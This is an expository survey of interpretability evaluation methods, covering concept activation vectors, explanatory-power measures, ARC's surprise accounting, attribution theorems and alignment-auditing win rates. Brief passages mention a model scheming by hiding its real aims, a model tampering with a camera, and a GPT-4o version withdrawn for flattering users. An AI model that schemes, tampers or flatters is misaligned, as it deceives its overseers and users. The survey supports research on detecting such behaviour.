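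The researchers concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked reasonable. They were mostly consistent across layers, and the irregular signs scored highly for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. But with the second comparison set, CAVs for opposite concepts were often the most similar to each other. The CAV for regular blood vessels, for example, had a positive similarity only to the one for irregular blood vessels. The researchers suspect that these CAVs reflected something in the comparison pictures they had in common.

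### Position and the choice of examples

CAVs can depend on where a concept appears in the picture. Nicolson and colleagues made separate CAVs for stripes on the left and stripes on the right, and tested them on the class "striped triangles on the left". The left-hand CAV had high scores, while the right-hand CAV's scores often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. This sensitivity to position was useful in their test because the class itself depended on position. It would be a problem for an analyst who wanted to test stripes in general but whose examples mostly had them on one side.

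In image networks whose activations form a grid, the analyst can check whether a CAV depends on position by measuring the length of its part at each grid position. Parts with near-zero length contribute almost nothing to the score. In the melanoma network, the CAV for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the CAV's classifier more accurate but hardly changed this pattern. Flipping is easy, but it is unsuitable for concepts whose meaning depends on position.

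Concept-based explanations in general depend on the choice of example set. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that different datasets of labelled concepts led to very different explanations of the same model. Wenkmann and Garreau note that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity if they come from different datasets. An explanation may therefore not hold beyond the pictures used to produce it, and repeated runs with the same concept examples cannot reveal this.

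Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. If a network recognises bedrooms with 90% accuracy, but a classifier trained on its activations recognises lamps with only 65% accuracy, it would be surprising if the network recognised bedrooms mainly by their lamps. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn, which may rule out subtle concepts that specialists care about, such as those in the melanoma example. In their experiments with people, explanations became much less useful with more than 32 concepts, so an analyst cannot make up for a poor choice of concepts by testing hundreds.

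### Reading a concept and using it

TCAV measures sensitivity because a network can contain information about a concept without using it, but this safeguard can fail. Suppose a layer has one neuron that responds to stripes and another that responds to grass, and the zebra logit is three times the grass neuron's value. A linear classifier could recognise stripes perfectly from the first neuron, even though changing that neuron would not affect the logit.

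The gradient is (0, 3), so with a perfect stripes CAV of (1, 0) the sensitivity is zero. But suppose the striped examples contain slightly more grass than the random pictures, and this makes the CAV (0.99, 0.14). The sensitivity is then 0.14 × 3 = 0.42 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1. Because only the sign counts, a small error in the CAV has given an irrelevant concept the highest possible score. That score could also pass the significance test, as with the suits in the pictures of CEOs.

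A more direct test is to change the concept in the input and measure how the output changes. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) did this in *CEBaB* for language models that predict the star rating of a restaurant review. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 real reviews, changing only the food, service, ambiance or noise in each rewrite. For example, a review that praised the lobster might be rewritten to criticise it. With the original reviews, the dataset contains 15,089 texts.

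The effect of an edit is the model's output for the edited review minus its output for the original. Suppose a model gives a review a probability of 0.8 of being positive and 0.2 of being negative, and editing what the review says about the food changes these to 0.3 and 0.7. The effect is (−0.5, 0.5). An explanation that predicts (−0.2, 0.2) gets the direction right but underestimates the size. CEBaB therefore uses separate error measures for direction, size and both together.

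Abraham and colleagues tested TCAV on four language models, with ratings divided into two, three or five levels, and report that it struggled to predict the direction of the effects better than random guessing. It estimated their size well with two levels but worse than random with three or five. For the main model they studied, BERT with five levels, the best overall method was a simple baseline that finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews, without looking inside the model.

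The comparison was not entirely fair to TCAV. The researchers used its sensitivities for individual reviews instead of its score for a class, and TCAV's designers did not intend these sensitivities to predict the effect of a complete rewrite. The baseline also had information that TCAV lacked about whether the food was changing from good to bad or from bad to good. But this missing information does not fully explain the result, because INLP, which removes a concept from the activations, also lacked it and tied for the best result on direction in the main experiment.

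In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a successor to CEBaB with longer texts and more concepts. They specified how the concepts affect one another and had GPT-4o write texts based on those concepts, including job applications, nurses' interviews and patients' descriptions of their symptoms. To change a concept, they worked out which other concepts would change as a result and had GPT-4o write the text again, keeping details such as the writer's background and the text's structure fixed. The measured effects are exact for these artificial texts, whereas CEBaB relies on people's judgment about what an edited review should look like.

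One of their tests asked whether a method could rank concepts by how much they affected a model's output. The score is the share of concept pairs that the method puts in the right order, so random ranking would get about 0.5. ConceptSHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among several concepts, used vectors from TCAV in this test. On the three models where the researchers tried it, it averaged between 0.33 and 0.46, depending on the dataset. A method that compares similar real examples, like the baseline in CEBaB, averaged between 0.85 and 0.92 on the same models.

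This is evidence against using CAVs to rank concepts by their total effect, but it does not test the TCAV score itself. ConceptSHAP adds its own calculations, and the benchmark counts indirect effects that a CAV is not designed to measure. In the job applications, for instance, changing an applicant's gender could also change their education or work experience.

Methods also rank differently on the two benchmarks. Explanations based on texts edited by a language model scored higher than matching methods on CEBaB but lower on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate the human edits in CEBaB well, but this does not guarantee that they predict the effects of a real change in the concept. Even a score based on measured effects therefore depends on how the researchers make the changes.

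### Alternatives to the standard CAV

Pattern-based CAVs are one of several methods that try to represent concepts more accurately. They address a problem with the classifier, which can learn a direction that differs from the concept's because the classifier also has to cancel noise. Suppose one neuron's activation is the strength of a concept plus some noise, and a second neuron's activation is the same noise alone. The classifier can best detect the concept by subtracting the second activation from the first, so the classifier's direction is (1, −1) before scaling. But the concept affects only the first neuron, so the concept's true direction is (1, 0). With a gradient of (0.2, 0.5), the true direction gives a sensitivity of 0.2, but the classifier's direction gives −0.3, which wrongly suggests that the concept hinders the class.

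A pattern-based CAV points in the direction the activations change as the concept gets stronger, which is (1, 0) in this example. If the labels are only "present" and "absent", fitting a straight line to each activation gives the difference of means, which takes little computation. But anything that tends to accompany the concept also affects the direction. If striped examples contain more grass, the CAV will include grass too, so this method reduces noise but does not solve entanglement.

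Other methods handle concepts that a flat boundary cannot separate from the random examples. An animal's coat might count as "spotted" whether the spots are dark on light or light on dark, and the two kinds of example could lie on opposite sides of the random pictures. Concept activation regions allow curved boundaries around the examples, but Wenkmann and Garreau found that the time needed to compute them grew with the square of the number of random examples, compared with linear growth for ordinary CAVs. A region also has no single direction that an analyst could compare with those of other concepts.

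Concept gradients replace the linear classifier with a nonlinear function that predicts the concept, and use that function's gradient, so the concept's direction can differ between inputs. The analyst has to train this function and check that it works. A more flexible function can also find complicated patterns that the network's later layers do not use, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about how the network makes decisions.

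Concepts can also be built into the network itself. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier that rewrites its activations as a combination of learned features and passes only this combination to later layers. Each class's logit is exactly the sum of these features' contributions. In one example, a feature for the colour yellow provides 4.3% of the logit for "school bus", whereas a TCAV score cannot be read as a share of the logit.

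The main drawback of FaCT is that it requires a special kind of network, so it cannot explain an existing conventional one. It also learns its own features instead of testing concepts that a person chooses, so a doctor interested in microaneurysms might find no feature that corresponds to them.

### Concept directions in language models

Researchers also use concept directions to steer language models, which means adding a concept's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Adding a direction for positive sentiment, for example, might make the text more cheerful. Steering requires a stable direction, so Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to use a large N and the difference of means applies here.

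*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and steering with them in two sizes of Gemma 2, a Google language model. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that changed the model's activations or weights. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. So a direction that detects a concept accurately may not be the best way to control the model's output.

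## The view that one principled measure of explanation exists

TCAV scores depend on an analyst's choice of concepts, examples and layers. Some researchers have instead looked for a measure that follows from a general definition of explanation. Their central idea is that a good explanation is simple and makes a phenomenon unsurprising. The phenomenon can be any fact that needs explaining, from a broken window to a network's accuracy, so one measure could in principle compare explanations of different kinds.

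### Explanatory power as a reduction in surprise

The idea comes from the philosophy of science. Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, give the example of a geologist who finds bent layers of bedrock. A prehistoric earthquake explains the bending to the extent that it makes the bending less surprising. Schupbach and Sprenger treat surprise as low probability and measure the power of a hypothesis h to explain a fact e as

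E(e, h) = [Pr(h|e) − Pr(h|¬e)] / [Pr(h|e) + Pr(h|¬e)]

where Pr(h|e) is the probability of the hypothesis if the fact is true, and Pr(h|¬e) is its probability if the fact is false. The result is 1 if the hypothesis guarantees the fact, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it rules the fact out.

Suppose the geologist has surveyed 100 sites. Earthquakes struck 20 of them, and 16 of those 20 have bent layers. Of the other 80 sites, 4 have bent layers. In total, 20 sites have bent layers, and 16 of these had an earthquake, so Pr(h|e) is 0.8. The remaining 80 sites have flat layers, and 4 of these had an earthquake, so Pr(h|¬e) is 0.05. The earthquake's explanatory power is therefore 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88.

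Schupbach and Sprenger proved that only this formula satisfies seven conditions. Four of them determine how a measure ranks explanations:

- It is a smooth function of the probabilities, with values from −1 to 1.
- Other things being equal, it increases with the statistical relevance of the hypothesis to the fact.
- It stays the same when someone adds an irrelevant claim to the hypothesis.
- If the fact would be certain were the hypothesis false, the measure does not depend on how probable the hypothesis was beforehand.

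Any measure that meets these four conditions ranks explanations by the ratio Pr(h|e)/Pr(h|¬e), which is 16 for the earthquake. The other three conditions set the scale: the measure must be a simple ratio, equal 0 exactly when the hypothesis and the fact are independent, and give a hypothesis opposite scores for a fact and its negation. An earthquake that scores 0.88 for bent layers therefore scores −0.88 for flat ones.

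The proof is only as convincing as the conditions. Schupbach and Sprenger (2014), in *Explanatory Power and Explanatory Justice*, accept that the one about prior probability is the weak spot in their account. Crupi and Tentori (2012), in *A Second Look at the Logic of Explanatory Power*, chose different conditions and arrived at a different measure:

- [Pr(e|h) − Pr(e)] / [1 − Pr(e)] if the hypothesis makes the fact more probable
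- [Pr(e|h) − Pr(e)] / Pr(e) if it makes the fact less probable

In the geologist's survey, the earthquake raises the probability of bent layers from 0.2 to 0.8, an increase of 0.6. The largest possible increase is 0.8, from 0.2 to 1, so the earthquake scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

The two measures treat irrelevant facts differently, but only in some cases. Both scores fall if the geologist wants the earthquake to explain a coin that landed heads as well as the bent layers. Schupbach and Sprenger's measure falls from 0.88 to 0.71, and Crupi and Tentori's from 0.75 to 0.33. Schupbach and Sprenger argue that the score should fall. Einstein's atomic theory explains the jittering of particles in a liquid well, but it is a worse explanation of that jittering and the mating season of a tree frog together. An older measure by the statistician I. J. Good, the logarithm of Pr(e|h)/Pr(e), would not fall,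 because adding the coin halves both probabilities.

The disagreement is about hypotheses that make a fact less probable. Suppose a coin lands tails ten times in a row, and someone proposes that the coin is fair. Adding a thousand irrelevant facts about dice to the facts being explained moves this hypothesis's negative score towards 0 on Schupbach and Sprenger's measure and leaves it unchanged on Crupi and Tentori's. Crupi and Tentori object that Schupbach and Sprenger's measure lets anyone improve a bad explanation's score by adding irrelevant facts. Schupbach and Sprenger reply that the score for the ten tails alone has not changed, and that the fair-coin hypothesis should be almost irrelevant to a set of facts nearly all about dice. Both sides define explanatory power as a reduction in surprise, so this definition does not determine a single formula.

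It may also ignore how far back an explanation traces the cause. Roche and Sober (2022), in *Purely Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, compare two explanations of a broken window: that a baseball hit it at 65 miles per hour, and that you threw a baseball, which then hit it at that speed. They think the longer explanation is more powerful because it traces the cause further back. But the throw does not make the break any more probable once we know about the impact, so none of the measures above gives the longer explanation a higher score. The same problem could arise in a neural network. The activations of its last hidden layer make its output completely unsurprising, but they do not explain how the network got from the input to those activations.

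These measures also don't penalize complexity. Irrelevant additions to a hypothesis don't lower its score, and any hypothesis that guarantees the fact gets the highest score. A list of a network's answers to every possible input would therefore get the highest score as an explanation of its accuracy. In 1968, Good proposed a measure that penalizes improbable hypotheses, with a constant that sets how much simplicity counts. Changing the constant can change which of two hypotheses scores higher.

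### Proof length and tightness

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain value. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a high minimum accuracy.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from different random starting points. Each one read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. All the networks worked in much the same way. They gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the whole number just below it, then copied the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the largest usually dominated.

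The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers, so it needs no explanation of how the network works. A shorter "cubic" proof uses the network's structure to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is correct on certain simple sequences related to an input, it is also correct on that input.

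Even shorter "sub-cubic" proofs replace parts of the network with approximations, such as the assumption that a number's weight depends only on its size. The proofs assume that the small errors in these approximations lower accuracy as much as possible, which guarantees that the real accuracy is at least as high as the proven value. The researchers estimated each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the guarantee.

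| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a technique that reduces the worst-case error | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than checking every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. This supports the idea that understanding a network reduces the computation needed to account for its behaviour. The proofs also test faithfulness without relying on human judgment. Some sub-cubic proofs assumed that one simple pattern accounted for how the network weighted the numbers. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees tended to be higher for networks that fitted this pattern better.

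But each proof has two scores, its length and the tightness of its guarantee. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic one, and its guarantee is 25 points lower. The method doesn't determine which is the better explanation.

A guarantee can also be low because it assumes the worst case, rather than because the explanation is poor. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately, the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became useless. They expect this problem to affect larger networks too. Their own networks had only one layer and performed a very simple task. They also report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

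### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, considers such proofs unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), written by Jacob Hilton, explains that a proof has to allow for every way in which parts of a network might interact. Often the parts do not interact in any special way, but proving this is very hard. For example, mathematicians have not proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although this is what one would expect if the digits behave like random ones.

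ARC proposes making such guesses with heuristic explanations. A heuristic explanation is based on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and it changes if someone finds more. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote one for the network that finds the largest number. Its estimates were much closer to the network's real accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. However, a heuristic estimate can be too high, whereas a valid proof never guarantees more accuracy than the network has.

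ARC scores heuristic explanations with surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise and an event with probability 1/8 has 3. The surprise of the explanation measures how much it specifies that could have been otherwise, and the surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the phenomenon still is. They correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the tightness of its guarantee, but since both are in bits, they can be added into a single score without an arbitrary conversion factor.

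Hilton demonstrates the method on a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's eight inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half. Each half has seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, and this is the phenomenon to explain.

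With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss and has a surprise of 1 bit. The total is 256 bits.

A simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR gate. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four possible pairs of inputs, so the probability of TRUE rises to 0.75. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits, and the total is about 107.25 bits.

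The NOT gates follow a pattern too. Each wire that leads into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the final gate's two inputs also form a pair. Exactly one wire has a NOT gate in each of the eight pairs that carry the circuit's inputs, while in each of the seven later pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, one per pair, which brings the explanation to 16 bits.

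The pattern makes the outputs of the two halves tend to differ. The circuit's inputs reach the two halves with opposite values, a correlation of −1. If the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation halves at each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The final gate outputs FALSE only when both halves do, and the probability of this falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125), or about 0.219. The probability of TRUE is then about 0.781. This leaves about 91.17 bits of surprise, for a total of about 107.17 bits.

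The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this adds 7 bits. This and the pattern of NOT gates make the bottom half always output the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
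|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR gate and the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All the gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates used 15 bits and saved only slightly more, but it was essential to the final explanation. An automatic search that kept only large, immediate improvements would have rejected it.

Hilton knows there is probably nothing more to find, because he built the circuit. He chose the top half at random, made the bottom half its negation and joined them with an OR gate. More generally, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the phenomenon. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

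Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, a principle that selects the model of a dataset with the shortest total description, counting both the model and whatever is needed to recover the data from it. Given the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, minimum description length would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. This simpler circuit summarises the data well but does not explain why Hilton's complicated circuit always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting instead takes the complicated circuit as given and compares explanations of how it works.

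The method can also show when a lookup table, which lists a network's answers, is a good explanation. Suppose a network can add any two numbers from 0 to 99. A table of all 10,000 sums would account for its answers, but an explanation of how it handles the digits and carries could account for them in far fewer bits. If the network had instead memorised 10,000 unrelated facts, there might be no shorter explanation, and ARC would accept the table. A rule that all explanations must be general, or that all must be short, would get one of these cases wrong.

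### Objections and replies

One objection is that the number of bits depends on how the analyst encodes the explanation. In the circuit, counting 1 bit for each pair of wires assumes that a NOT gate is as likely to be present as absent. If only 30% of wires had NOT gates, a matching pair would take about 0.79 bits and a mismatched pair about 1.25. The explanation that includes the final OR gate and the NOT gates would then total about 107.7 bits, worse than the 107.25 for the OR gate alone. The full explanation would still have by far the lowest total, about 23.5 bits. A change of encoding can thus reverse a small difference without reversing a large one. Choosing the encoding is harder in a trained network, because nobody picked the weights by a simple random process.

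The score also depends on which phenomenon is being explained. The 23-bit explanation accounts for the circuit's output but not for each gate's output. For a trained network, ARC usually tries to explain the loss, which is the average error that training reduces. A dangerous but rare behaviour might hardly affect the loss, so an explanation could score well without mentioning it. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a similar problem for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. The explanation would have to cover scheming, even though scheming is irrelevant to the model's performance, without wasting space on everything else that is irrelevant.

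ARC proposes explaining the behaviours that matter. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of a model that often predicts that a smiling face will appear on a camera. A useful explanation must be specific enough to show whether the model is predicting that a person will be there or that someone will tamper with the camera. Researchers can then use surprise accounting to compare explanations of the chosen behaviour, but people still have to decide which behaviours to explain.

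Low surprise also does not make an explanation readable. ARC accepts this, and considers it much harder to find an explanation people can understand than to find any explanation at all. ARC imagined that an explanation of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, could have as many parameters as the model itself. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations written in a formal language, which an algorithm would use to estimate a network's behaviour. Such an explanation could help detect dangerous behaviour without anyone reading it. But a doctor or auditor who has to understand a decision could not use it directly, so the score does not measure how useful an explanation is to people.

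The method is still partly informal, because ARC wants explanations to support "mechanistic" estimates but has not formally defined them. Roughly, a mechanistic estimate follows from a network's structure, while a sampling estimate generalises from examples. Suppose the known structure suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 for all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling would suggest an average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would treat only those 100 inputs as exceptions, because nothing in the known structure connects them to the rest. ARC considers this distinction clear enough to guide research, but other researchers would need a precise definition to apply the measure consistently.

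### Tests on trained and random networks

ARC has applied surprise accounting to trained networks, but only to very small ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The networks ARC has studied the most take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of the three networks in ARC's case study has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's researchers divided the possible inputs into regions in which the network behaves like a simple weighted sum, and checked each region. They counted 14 bits for the signs of the parameters and the sizes of some of them. Comparing the two weights in four regions added 4 bits. In two other regions, the weights were equal to within about one part in 2,000, which added about 22 bits. Their estimate of the error rate was very close to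 the measured one, so almost no surprise remained.

The total was about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, and such a match is its criterion for full understanding. The judgment is approximate because ARC did not measure the optimisation independently.

Checking every region would not be a good explanation of a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the explanation would soon take more bits than the network's own weights, which is the same problem a lookup table has. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries, and believes it "more-or-less" fully understands the result.

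ARC has not managed this for a network with 432 parameters, which finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what several of its neurons do, such as one that approximately tracks the largest of the numbers so far, excluding the most recent. They used what they had learned to build a larger network by hand that was 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other neurons had many strong connections, and the researchers' approximations were less accurate for more complex neurons. They could not turn their partial understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. This is a demanding standard, since many published explanations of circuits in language models are also partial.

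ARC now focuses on a different score, the squared error of a mechanistic estimate for a given amount of computation. The benchmark is random sampling, which averages the network's outputs over n random inputs and has an expected squared error of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the outputs. ARC conjectures that, with a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The conjecture requires good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that an explanation can't simply contain the answer.

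Understanding could help most with rare events. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions are all met, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

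This newer score is more practical than surprise accounting, but it brings back two quantities, error and computation. Comparing an estimate with sampling combines them into a simple test at each computing budget. The test does not always produce a single ranking, because one estimate could be better with a small budget and another with a large one. ARC still uses surprise accounting to define full understanding, but says it is less focused on reaching that goal.

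The new approach has worked on larger networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method that estimates the average output of a random multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic type of neural network, without running it. For wide networks, which have many neurons in each layer, the method was more accurate than sampling both in theory and in practice. ARC and AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning contests, then launched a competition to improve on the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

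Random networks are easier to treat as unstructured because nobody has trained them to do anything. ARC says in its post on random networks that it is still working on extending the method to trained ones. One idea is to describe a trained network's weights as random draws from a more structured distribution. The description of that distribution would be a compressed version of the weights and serve as the explanation.

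## The view that each task needs one agreed success rate

By judging its methods on how accurately they estimate a network's output, ARC moved from a general definition of explanation towards performance on a particular task. Other researchers start with the task. They see no need for a measure that ranks heat maps, circuits and sentences in the abstract. Instead, they choose something people want to do, such as finding a hidden flaw in a model, and score each tool by its uplift:

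uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Suppose auditors find the flaw in 30 of 100 attempts without a tool, 45 with a heat map and 40 with descriptions of neurons. The heat map raises the success rate by 15 percentage points and the descriptions raise it by 10, so the heat map is better for this task, although the descriptions could be better for another. Researchers have to agree on the test for their results to be comparable.

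Orgad and colleagues add that researchers should also compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, such as rewording the prompt or training the model further. They call comparing the methods only with one another "grading on a curve". If auditors could find the flaw in 50 of 100 attempts just by questioning the model, there would be little reason to use either tool on its own.

### Why attributions can fail on a concrete question

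Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) support this view mathematically in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They study questions about how a model would respond to a change in one feature. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, or a hospital might ask whether a model relies on the watermark on an X-ray.

Many people answer such questions with attribution methods such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients. Both compare the input with a baseline, which can be a single reference input, such as a black image, or a whole dataset. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by that feature's change from baseline to input. SHAP reveals a feature's value alongside different combinations of the other features and averages the effect.

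Both methods are complete and linear:

- A method is complete if the attributions of all the features add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline.
- A method is linear if it can treat features separately whenever the model does. If the model computes one number from each feature and adds these numbers up, each feature's attribution must be the same as if its part were the whole model.

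These reasonable-sounding properties make attributions depend on how the model behaves far from the input. Suppose three models decide on loans from income alone. The applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline income is $20,000. The table gives each model's probability of approval at four incomes.

| Model | $20,000 (baseline) | $45,000 | $50,000 (applicant) | $55,000 | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
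| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |

Income is the only feature, so completeness requires its attribution to equal the output at $50,000 minus the output at $20,000. Income has the same attribution in models A and B, although a raise would help the applicant under A and hurt the applicant under B. Model C matches A at all three incomes near the applicant's, but income's attribution in C is zero, which could suggest that income does not matter. Linearity extends the problem to models that add up the effects of several features.

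Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, because there is always a model that combines the two. Suppose someone sees only the attribution and uses a rule to guess whether the output rises or falls near the input. Let a be the rule's probability of being right on the rising model it handles worst, and b the same for falling models. For every complete and linear method, and every rule,

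a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives a total of 1 (0.5 + 0.5), as does always answering "rises" (1 + 0). No rule can therefore guarantee better results than random guessing. This also holds for other pairs of behaviours, such as "changes" and "stays the same". The theorem assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the range in question, and that the possible models include simple functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

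The theorem rules out a guarantee, but attributions could still be informative for the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets of tables and images, training ten networks on each. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions could predict the direction of the effect, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, so they give little evidence about larger regions, which people are more likely to ask about.

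The researchers advise defining the end task concretely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a raise would help, the applicant's adviser can enter several higher incomes and compare the outputs. This approach can outperform more complex attribution methods.

These results are good evidence that a principled property does not make a method useful for every question. Gradients are not complete, but they are reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes, where complete and linear methods offer no guarantee. The theorem does not show that SHAP is useless for other purposes, such as dividing up the difference between an output and the baseline. It also does not show that a success rate captures everything people want from an explanation. For example, the applicant can learn from querying the model directly that a raise would help, without learning why.

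### An auditing agent's win rate

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks (2025) of Anthropic proposes one kind of success rate for the whole field of alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for concerning goals or behaviours. He suggests that researchers should build tools that raise the win rate of an auditing agent, an AI system that carries out audits by itself. The win rate would be the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds on standard testbeds, such as models with planted behaviours.

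Marks compares this with perplexity, which researchers use to compare designs for language models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Marks accepts that someone could game this number, but says that in practice researchers trust it enough to make lowering it their goal. Without a similar number for alignment, he argues, new researchers are unsure what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are working, and the field relies too much on the opinions of a few prominent people.

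Anthropic had recently built three auditing agents and measured how their success changed with the tools they were given. Marks considers this comparison of tools more important than the agents. He applies the same approach to model diffing, which looks for differences between two models, such as the same model before and after training. Researchers usually check whether the differences they find look real. Marks would instead give the diffing tool to an agent and measure whether the agent succeeds more often at tasks such as discovering that training on insecure code has made a model broadly misaligned.

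Marks claims only that the win rate "has the right shape" to measure progress, not that it is ready for use, because several problems remain. Anthropic had only one high-quality testbed for open-ended audits, so it developed and tested its agents on the same one. Researchers who know what is wrong with a model might also accidentally steer an agent towards the answer. Planted behaviours let researchers check whether an agent finds every known problem, but tools that work on them may fail on problems that arise naturally. Marks suggests also using released models whose faults later became known, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. The testbeds would also have to change as AI develops.

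One commenter on the post questioned whether small improvements in the win rate matter. They expected most tools either to fail almost completely on a given testbed or to solve it almost every time. With five testbeds, for example, one tool might raise the win rate from 0% to 100% on one testbed and do nothing on the others, while another might raise it from 50% to 70% on all five. Both raise the average by 20 points, but only the first finds a problem that auditors had always missed. Marks replied that he took gradual improvements more seriously. He also pointed out that agents can repeat an audit, which people cannot do once they know the answer.

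### Ngo's objection and Marks's reply

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Marks's post that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms. He argued that great science introduces new concepts, and that no existing number can compare new concepts with old ones. For example, predicting which open problems in biology the theory of evolution would solve would have been about as hard as inventing the theory. Ngo thinks physicists would have missed most later progress if they had started optimising a number after Galileo, because they could not have known which numbers mattered.

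Ngo also thinks bad metrics are worse than none, because they mislead people. He thinks some of the problems Marks describes are healthy. In his view, new researchers in a confusing field should be unsure what to work on, and should learn to judge research for themselves instead of optimising a measure that someone else designed.

Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove that an insight is real. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did this in 1945 when they produced a far larger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said he was proposing one particular metric, not metrics in general. In his view, Ngo's argument applies to any concrete problem that researchers set in advance, whether or not they measure success with a number. Marks said that if Ngo thought the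 win rate was a bad metric, he should explain what was wrong with it.

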